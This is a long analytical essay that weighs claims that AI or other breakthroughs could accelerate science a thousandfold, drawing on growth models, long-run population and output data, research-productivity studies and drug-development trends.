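# Could a technological breakthrough speed up science a thousandfold and lead to an electronic civilisation?

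## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers on the future of technology have proposed that a breakthrough, usually machines more intelligent than people, will make science advance about a thousand times faster than it does now. Some of them add that a society of electronic minds will then replace human society or merge with it. The idea dates back to the 1960s and is often called "the singularity", a term popularised by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

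The question combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. Thousandfold acceleration means science advancing 1,000 times faster than now. An electronic civilisation is a society of electronic minds that can sustain and reproduce itself. Engineers might build these minds as machines or copy them from human brains. Science could speed up enormously with people still running it, and electronic minds could form a society in which science moved at an ordinary pace. Take-off is a looser term for any period in which technological progress feeds on itself and becomes much faster than before, whether or not the increase approaches a thousandfold.

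### Good's argument

Most later versions of the claim rest on a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and colleague of Alan Turing. Good had tried out the material in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In the central passage, which appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

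The loop in this argument, where AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

Good's inference is hard to fault, but he does not quantify "better". If each machine takes a year to design its successor (the generation time) and each successor is twice as capable, ten generations give a factor of 1,024 in ten years. If the generation time also halves with each generation, the intervals add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and all later generations fit inside two years. If the generation time stays at a year but the gains shrink, with the first successor 100 per cent better, the next 50 per cent, the next 25 per cent and so on, capability levels off at slightly under five times where it started, even though every machine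 is better than its designer. Good's premises hold in all three cases. Choosing between them requires facts about how hard each improvement is, which Good's definition does not provide. The definition also does not cover any science other than the design of machines.

### Where the thousand comes from

The figure of a thousand comes mostly from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to make the next, so its pace rises exponentially. When one method reaches its limits, he argued, another takes over. Computing had already gone through five methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the cost of computing had fallen at an increasing rate. He held that the rate of progress for technology as a whole was doubling about every decade, so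 the 21st century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the rate of 2001. The 20th century had brought only about 25 years' worth, so the new century would see "almost a thousand times greater technological change than its predecessor". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) lowered the 20th century's total to about 20 years and changed "almost a thousand" to "about one thousand".

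Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end reproduces Kurzweil's sums. The first decade after 2000 is then worth 10 × 2 years of progress, the next 10 × 4, and the last 10 × 1,024, for a total of 20,460. The same method run backwards (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) gives 20 years for the 20th century. It also gives Kurzweil's figure of a century of progress in 25 calendar years (20 + 40 + half of 80). If the pace rises smoothly within each decade, the totals are lower, about 14,800 years and 14 years. The ratio between the centuries is 1,024 either way, because ten doublings fit into a hundred years, so Kurzweil's thousandfold figure depends entirely on the ten-year doubling time.

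The thousandfold figure also compares two whole centuries, which doesn't mean that science would run a thousand times faster. By Kurzweil's figures, progress in the 21st century averages 200 times the pace of 2000, and the pace reaches a thousand times that of 2000 only around 2100. By 2026 it should be about six times the pace of 2000.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates what twenty thousand years of progress in a century would imply about the past. Progress would grow by 7 per cent a year and double every ten years, so there would have been as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post concludes that this cannot be right. Kurzweil has a partial answer, since he thought the doubling time had been longer in the past, which means the ten-year figure cannot be applied to prehistory. But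 he did apply it to the 20th century, where the objection still has force. With ten-year doublings, everything people achieved between 1900 and 1920, including both theories of relativity, amounts to two or three weeks of progress at the pace of 2000. That is very hard to believe about science, though less strange about what Kurzweil was tracking. One of his measures was the time a new communications technology took to reach a quarter of Americans, which fell from 35 years for the telephone to 7 for the World Wide Web.

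The 2001 essay also uses the figure of a thousand in a way that is closer to thousandfold acceleration. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and comments, "One year would be like a millennium." With a million in place of a thousand, he writes, an hour would produce a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so he converts thinking speed into progress one for one. He cautiously adds nothing for the scientists' greater intelligence, but he also makes the very large assumption that nothing delays their work.

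Alexander Bolonkin (1999), a specialist in computer science and mathematics, predicted in *The twenty-first century*, an article in the journal *Kybernetes*, that an electronic brain would improve itself until it surpassed the human brain "by hundreds and thousands of times in all fields". He expected science to accelerate greatly after that and an "electronic civilization" to displace humanity. His figure refers to the brain's abilities, and he did not estimate how much science would speed up.

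### What a thousandfold would mean

At a thousand times the present pace, science would make a century of progress in about 37 days and a year of progress in a little under nine hours. A four-year doctorate would span four thousand years of progress. If the last hundred years are any guide, every 37 days would have to bring the equivalent of penicillin, the transistor, the structure of DNA and everything else discovered or invented since 1926. Reaching that pace would take roughly ten doublings of the present one.

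A more modest claim is that science could speed up about tenfold, fitting a century of science into a decade. That would still be extraordinary, but it takes only a little over three doublings of speed. A thousandfold speedup is a hundred times greater, so even strong evidence for the tenfold claim may not support the thousandfold one at all.

### Four quantities

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from treating a gain in one quantity as a gain in another.

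How fast a researcher thinks depends on the brain or machine doing the thinking. Kurzweil notes that neurons perform their basic operations several million times more slowly than electronic circuits do. This suggests that thought could be much faster, but not by how much, because nobody knows how many circuit operations it takes to produce a good idea.

The amount of research labour depends on the number of researchers, human or artificial, and the hours they work. Labour and speed are poor substitutes for each other. A thousand researchers can try a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot start today on an idea that depends on next month's result. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, a single researcher who thinks a thousand times faster will solve it sooner than they will.

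The speed of AI progress concerns only AI systems. Much of AI research consists of writing and running programs, so AI could improve very quickly while most laboratories continued at their usual pace. The speed of science as a whole covers every field, from number theory to forest ecology and drug testing, and it is the only one of the four that the claim of thousandfold acceleration is about.

Thinking a thousand times faster can speed up a research project by much less. A biologist's project might take 200 days, with 100 spent reading, planning and analysing and 100 spent waiting for cells to grow. If she could think a thousand times faster, the thinking would take about two and a half hours, but the cells would still need 100 days, so the project would go about twice as fast. If the waiting had taken only 20 of the 200 days, the project would go about ten times as fast.

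In general, if a share *w* of the time cannot shrink and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole goes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *s* at 1,000, a waiting share of just 1 per cent holds the overall gain to 91. Even an infinitely fast thinker could not reach a thousandfold unless waiting took up a thousandth of the project or less, which in this case is under five hours.

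With so much time to think between results, the biologist could change her method. She could plan many experiments to run side by side, replace some of them with calculation, and get more out of old data. The formula describes a project whose method stays fixed, and a better method lowers *w*. How far *w* can fall depends on cells, instruments and patients, and will differ a great deal between fields; mathematics has almost no waiting of this kind to begin with.

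### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about take-off also depend on the kind of growth people have in mind. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

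| Year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: 20 / (20 − year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |
| 100 | 1,024 | no meaning |

The hyperbolic quantity grows at 5 per cent a year when its size is 1, 10 per cent when its size is 2 and 20 per cent when its size is 4. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and all of them fit inside 20 years. The exponential quantity takes a century to grow a thousandfold. Yet the two columns are almost the same for the first ten years, and with noisy data nobody could tell them apart, so it is hard to predict a take-off from a short run of figures. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail at some point before its final date. The formula doesn't show whether that will happen at, say,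 three times the starting size or a thousand times.

Kurzweil's model falls between the two. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which produces what he calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially with time. Such a curve eventually overtakes any plain exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil accepts that growth rates stay finite, but writes that the curve will look vertical to people without enhanced minds. His equations describe computers and do not include science as a separate quantity. He relies on historical examples to extend the model to technology in general.

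### What kinds of evidence bear on the claim

Figures for population and economic output over thousands of years can show whether growth has ever sped up as the world got larger, and so whether a take-off would have a precedent, but not whether a larger world still leads to faster growth. If discoveries keep getting harder, research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, falls, and a thousandfold rise in effort produces much less than a thousandfold rise in progress. Some research tools have already improved a thousandfold or more, and their effect on the sciences that use them is about the closest historical test of the claim.

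Mathematical models can show what must be true for self-improvement to explode rather than fizzle out. Statistical estimates put rough values on those conditions, usually using data from before AI did much research. Controlled tests give more direct evidence by measuring uplift, meaning how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it, but only on the tasks chosen for the test. The place to look for whether this uplift leads to faster AI progress is inside the AI companies, and the place to look for whether it leads to faster science is mathematics and the natural sciences. The time that experiments and clinical trials need affects the maximum speedup, because it determines how much of the work faster thinking cannot shorten. Forecasts show what informed people expect, and old forecasts can be checked against what happened.

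Even a very large measured acceleration of science would not settle the claim about an electronic civilisation, because it would not establish that electronic minds could maintain and reproduce themselves without people, or that people would hand over control to them.

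## Growth of population and output over the very long run

No measure of scientific progress goes back thousands of years, but historians have rough estimates of world population, from which economists have estimated world output. Until about 1800, better technology mainly increased the number of people and hardly made them richer, so population growth is a fair stand-in for the growth of practical knowledge.

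### A formula with a date in it

The best-known curve for world population came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the way biologists describe animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth per head falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three reasoned that a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow faster per head. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

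population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, and the formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The typical error over the 24 estimates was about 7 per cent.

For 1960, 66.87 years before the infinite point, the formula gives 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives about 27 billion, over three times the 7.8 billion who were alive. On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion people. Even if the infinite point is moved to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020.

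The hyperbolic curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population took a surprisingly long time to fail. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date when the curve becomes infinite. But the curve required a doubling time of 20 years by 1987, 10 by 2007 and three and a half by 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in human fertility. Von Foerster and colleagues had felt fairly safe because they were extending a two-thousand-year record by only 4 per cent, but almost all of the growth on a hyperbola happens in that last 4 per cent.

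### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize, gave the hyperbola a mechanism. Once somebody has had an idea, any number of people can use it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence level, so that better technology turns into more people. Putting the two together gives

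growth rate of population = *g* × population / (1 − *α*)

where *g* is research productivity per person and 1 − *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of land. The growth rate is proportional to population, which is what makes the growth hyperbolic.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to one million BC. The table uses his figures, and its last column shows the growth rate divided by the population. If his simplest model held exactly, that column would be constant.

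| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year, per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The last column varies by a factor of about 30, but the growth rate varies by a factor of nearly 7,000, so larger populations did grow faster, very roughly in proportion to their size. A thousandfold acceleration therefore has a precedent of a kind, but it took most of a million years. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the growth rate rose by a factor of about 450.

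A correlation over time can't show that more people caused more invention, since better technology also increases population. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last Ice Age ended about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His account of what Europeans found around 1500 appears in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* and *More people, more ideas*. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. Flinders Island had about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the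 sea cut them off.

The ranking matches the model's prediction, and it is hard to explain if the size of a society doesn't affect invention. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its strength.

### How good the old figures are

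Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, objected that many of the ancient figures are partly guesswork, and that some of the guesses already depend on a theory of how populations grow. In Kremer's table, population grew by an average of 0.038 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061 per cent between AD 1 and 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the true population in AD 1 were one and a half times the estimate, 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and growth would have slowed. An error of that size would not be surprising. Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites also suggest bursts of fast growth in some regions well before AD 1.

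The objection undermines the idea that growth accelerated smoothly throughout history, and the data fit a few sudden jumps about as well. It does not apply to the acceleration after 1500, where the figures are much better, and the errors in the earlier figures would have to be enormous for hunter-gatherers to have grown as fast as farmers.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charted historical milestones instead of population. He combined 15 lists of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line heading towards the present, as if history were speeding up towards a climax. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of the data, objected that the result depends on who picks the milestones.

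The choice of events matters because people remember recent events in much more detail than old ones. Suppose somebody picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and so on down to ten. The gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have got the same line, pointing to 1900. Agreement among 15 lists is weak evidence if all 15 compilers favoured recent events in this way.

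### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought growth had sped up in a few jumps. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world output over two million years as a series of eras, each with exponential growth at its own rate. He tried two ways of joining the eras. His preferred version lets each transition be sharp or gradual. The other adds four exponential curves. He found one of these curves hard to interpret, and it seems to serve only to smooth the industrial transition. The speed-ups can be calculated from his doubling times.

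| Era | Doubling time, preferred version | Speed-up | Doubling time, simple sum | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 230,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 860 years | 267 times |
| (unnamed, from 1730) | | | 58 years | 15 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 15 years | 4 times |

Both versions had an average error of less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. A closer fit is to be expected, because both versions have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola.

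None of these jumps reaches a thousandfold, and the largest is about a quarter of that. The industrial jump is probably smaller than in the preferred version, where a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 per cent a year. The world economy has never sustained that rate. Hanson's explanation was that the world was still in a slow transition, with industry's contribution overtaking farming's only in 2020, but that year has passed without the faster growth. World output has doubled roughly every 15 to 25 years since 1950, which implies an industrial speed-up of about 35 to 60 times.

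Hanson then asked what another jump like the earlier ones would bring. In his preferred version, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At a thousand times the recent pace it would double every five to nine days, so his projection is within a factor of three of a thousandfold speed-up, at least for the economy. This is the closest long-run history comes to supporting the claim, but it rests on two or three past transitions and a starting doubling time of 6.3 years that looks wrong. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to 4 years. The dates are no more reliable, since the preferred version would have the industrial era ending in 1976 or 1996 if it lasted as many doublings as either of the two eras before it.

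Hanson also gives figures for science itself. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of "important" discoveries had doubled about every 20 years. In 1750, world output was taking around a century to double. By these measures, science grew far faster than the economy for two centuries, but its growth was exponential rather than hyperbolic.

### Roodman's projection

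David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which then affects how fast it grows. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that growth might be less stable than it looks, rather than as a literal prediction.

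In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a model of this kind explained that specifying how chance works makes a model testable, because it can then turn out to be wrong. If a researcher just draws a curve and calls every departure from it an error, any curve will fit, even the Manhattan skyline. But the commenter admitted that the data are so bad that the mathematics may add little to an ordinary argument.

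Participants in another online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, raised two problems with the projection. First, Roodman's model ignores that slow periods tend to persist and that the world economy has been in one for about 40 years. One participant thought that allowing for this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years, to between 2067 and 2087 or later. Second, past acceleration may have come from population growth, in which case the model extends a trend whose cause has gone.

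### The broken link

The second problem seems to me the more serious one for any projection of this sort.

 It applies to every curve in this section that runs through the 20th century.

World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 per cent. Until then, extra output had fed extra people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. As countries grew richer, parents had fewer children, and extra output raised incomes instead. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth also rises with income at first and falls once people are rich enough, so growth eventually stops accelerating.

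Scott Alexander (2019), in the essay *1960*, called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He also gave the standard reply, which he credited largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI could turn money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more computers and run more AI systems on them, without waiting twenty years for new researchers to grow up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expresses the amount of AI labour as the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI systems use it. If AI systems do research that improves their own efficiency, the same computers supply more research labour, which restores the feedback from output to researchers.

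The reply avoids the biological limit that made von Foerster's formula fail, since the number of AI researchers could double in a month without being limited by fertility. It works only if AI systems can do all or nearly all of a researcher's job, because otherwise the people doing the rest would limit the pace of research. It also works only if research labour grows at least as fast as ideas get harder to find. Long-run history can't settle whether either condition would hold. For most of the past, the population took centuries to double, which gave people time to experiment, and nobody knows how much of the old relationship would hold if the number of researchers doubled every month.

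### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for signs of a take-off in the present economy. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In his model, firms use labour and information capital, such as computers and software, and information capital becomes more productive every year. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is above 1, firms keep replacing people with cheaper computing, and growth rises without limit. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. With an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital productivity rising by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70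 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this and applied them to American data up to about 2015. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of 12 indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has since reused three of the tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | None: hard to measure |
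| Productivity growth rises | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: singularity about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | None: direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive: over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
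| Productivity grows quickly but statistics miss it | Negative | None: hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His two positive results deserve less confidence than their dates suggest, because he extended slow trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. But a take-off would by definition depart from such trends. The negative result on capital and output is also doubtful. The Stanford researchers left that test out because each machine in an automated economy might produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output could fall.

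Not everyone accepts that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has to be above 1. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which production generates data, and the data make capital better at the tasks people do. Growth can become explosive even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at any given moment, because enough data eventually let capital take over those tasks. This requires both data and capital.

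In July 2026, two of Stanford's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ratings were for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which began rising long before current AI. The method compares recent values with 2010 levels, so an old upward trend gets a strong rating just by continuing. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to rise in a take-off, showed no break.

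Investment has changed much more. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is therefore good evidence of what the firms expect, though firms have been wrong about booms before.

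Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The fall resembles the shift towards capital that Nordhaus's model predicts, but tariffs may explain part of it. The official measure counts customs duties in output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, removed such taxes and found that up to early 2026 the dramatic fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

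Productivity growth has picked up a little. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated growth of 2.7 per cent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and saw the effect of AI in it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in output per hour at 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019. Both rates are well above the 1.5 per cent average from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but the first estimate was 3.6 per cent and quarterly figures vary widely. Output per hour doubles in 29 years at 2.4 per cent a year, while output would double in less than four years at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent.

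## Research productivity and past thousandfold gains in tools

Whether AI can restore the link between output and invention depends partly on how fast ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of some useful quantity, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They calculated the number of researchers as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it includes equipment but doesn't rise just because salaries do. If 100 researchers raise yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later 1,000 researchers raise them at the same rate, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

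Their best-known case is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On average, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

The other cases show falls of similar size. The ranges in the table come from narrower and broader counts of the relevant research.

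| What researchers were improving | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | To hold progress steady, effort must double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 years |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 years |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Survival of heart disease | about 1970–2011 | 3.7–7.2% | 10–19 years |
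| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 13 years |

Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

These results depend on counting progress in percentages. A chip researcher in 2014 added roughly 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971, but was less productive only in percentage terms. Economists prefer percentages because a 2 per cent gain means about as much to a rich country as to a poor one, but discoveries have no such natural unit.

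The fields also differ widely in how much they progressed as research became harder. Transistor counts rose about two-millionfold while research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. The productivity of the American economy rose only about fourfold while research productivity fell 41-fold. A breakthrough could therefore advance one technology a very long way but run into difficulty much sooner in other fields.

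### Cheaper computing and cheaper genomes

Bloom and colleagues measured research as a whole. Another approach is to look at sciences in which a single input became at least a thousand times cheaper, and see whether those sciences sped up by as much.

Computing is the most extreme case. In 1976 a Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of its day, cost about $8 million and could do up to 160 million calculations a second. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 80 trillion, though at lower precision. That is over a billion times more computing per dollar, even before adjusting for inflation.

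Few sciences have used computers as heavily as weather forecasting. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, reported that forecasts had gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. If computing power doubles every two years, it rises a thousandfold in two decades, and in that time forecasts gain two days. Some of that gain comes from satellites and better methods. The atmosphere is chaotic, and small errors multiply from day to day, so each extra day requires a large improvement in everything that goes into the forecast. The two extra days help farmers and sailors a great deal, but they are far from a thousandfold speedup of meteorology.

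The cost of reading a human genome has fallen almost as much, and over a much shorter period. It fell about 190,000-fold, from about $95 million in 2001 to around $500 today, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. New sequencing machines arrived in 2008 and brought a decade's worth of savings in a single year. If the cost had only halved every two years, a genome would still have cost about $66,000 in 2022. The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds. They cover producing the sequence but not most of the work of interpreting it.

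Cheap sequencing has changed biology. Researchers can now compare the genomes of very large numbers of people, and doctors can identify the faulty gene behind many rare diseases. A medical researcher in 2001 might well have expected it to lead to many new drugs too.

### New drugs per dollar

Drug research tools other than sequencing also improved. Jack Scannell, a biomedical researcher and former drug-industry analyst, and his colleagues gave several examples in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. The labour needed to work out a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography fell at least a thousandfold from its 1960s level. Automated screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of testing about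 tenfold from the mid-1990s.

Over the same decades, drug research became less productive. American regulators approved about a hundredth as many new drugs per billion dollars of research in 2010 as in 1950, after adjusting for inflation, a halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues called this trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* extends the trend, as a joke aimed at Kurzweil, to 2329, when one new drug would cost more than the world's entire output.

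Drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending soared, so a thousandfold gain in some of the tools did not produce anything like a thousandfold gain in new drugs. Better tools may well have kept approvals per dollar from falling faster, but nobody can observe what the industry would have achieved without them.

In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives two main reasons. One is past success. A drug becomes much cheaper when its patent expires, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a good, cheap rival. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 per cent today. Companies have therefore moved to diseases that defeated earlier researchers, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

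The other reason is that researchers have no good way of telling which candidates will work in patients. They rely on animals, cell cultures and computer models, which predict poorly for many of the remaining diseases. Scannell argues that the quality of the prediction usually matters more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many candidates.

Screening a thousand times as many drug candidates can be no more useful than moderately improving the test used to screen them. Suppose that candidates' true merit, meaning how well they would work in patients, follows a bell curve, and that their scores on a laboratory test have a correlation of 0.4 with it. If a company tests a thousand candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that candidate's true merit will on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the company tests a million, the figure rises to about 1.9. A test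 with a correlation of 0.6 would achieve the same with the original thousand.

Since 2010 the decline has stopped, at least for now. Approvals have roughly doubled, which Scannell attributes partly to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a laboratory model that predicts well and find the patients who have the fault. But such diseases are often rare, so each new drug can help fewer people. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, where single genes matter less.

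Forecast returns on drug research have also improved, helped by a few very profitable drugs, but new drugs are not getting cheaper to develop. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) gives a forecast return on research at 20 large drug companies of 7.0 per cent for 2025, up from 1.2 per cent in 2022. Without the new class of diabetes and obesity drugs that includes Ozempic, it would be 2.9 per cent. The average cost of developing a drug rose by a fifth, from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *'Seismic shift' as obesity overtakes cancer for R&D returns*.

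### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown across all of science. They used an index based on citations, which ranges from −1 to 1. A work counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the sources it drew on, presumably because it has replaced them. If later papers cite both, the work counts as building on its sources. Suppose six later papers cite only the work, two cite both the work and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The index is then (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

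Across 45 million papers, the average disruption index fell by over 90 per cent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. Across 3.9 million American patents, it fell by roughly 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. This is consistent with science needing more effort to produce the same number of breakthroughs, but it could also mean that science produces as many breakthroughs as ever along with much more routine work.

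Critics doubt that the large fall in the index reflects a real decline in disruptiveness. *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (Vincent Holst and colleagues, 2024) points out that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, the maximum, once it is cited, because the database lists no sources that later papers could also cite. Many old papers lack recorded references only because the database is incomplete. As records improved, fewer papers received false top scores, and the average fell. Other critics showed that longer reference lists also lower the index, since a later paper then has more chances to cite one of the sources.

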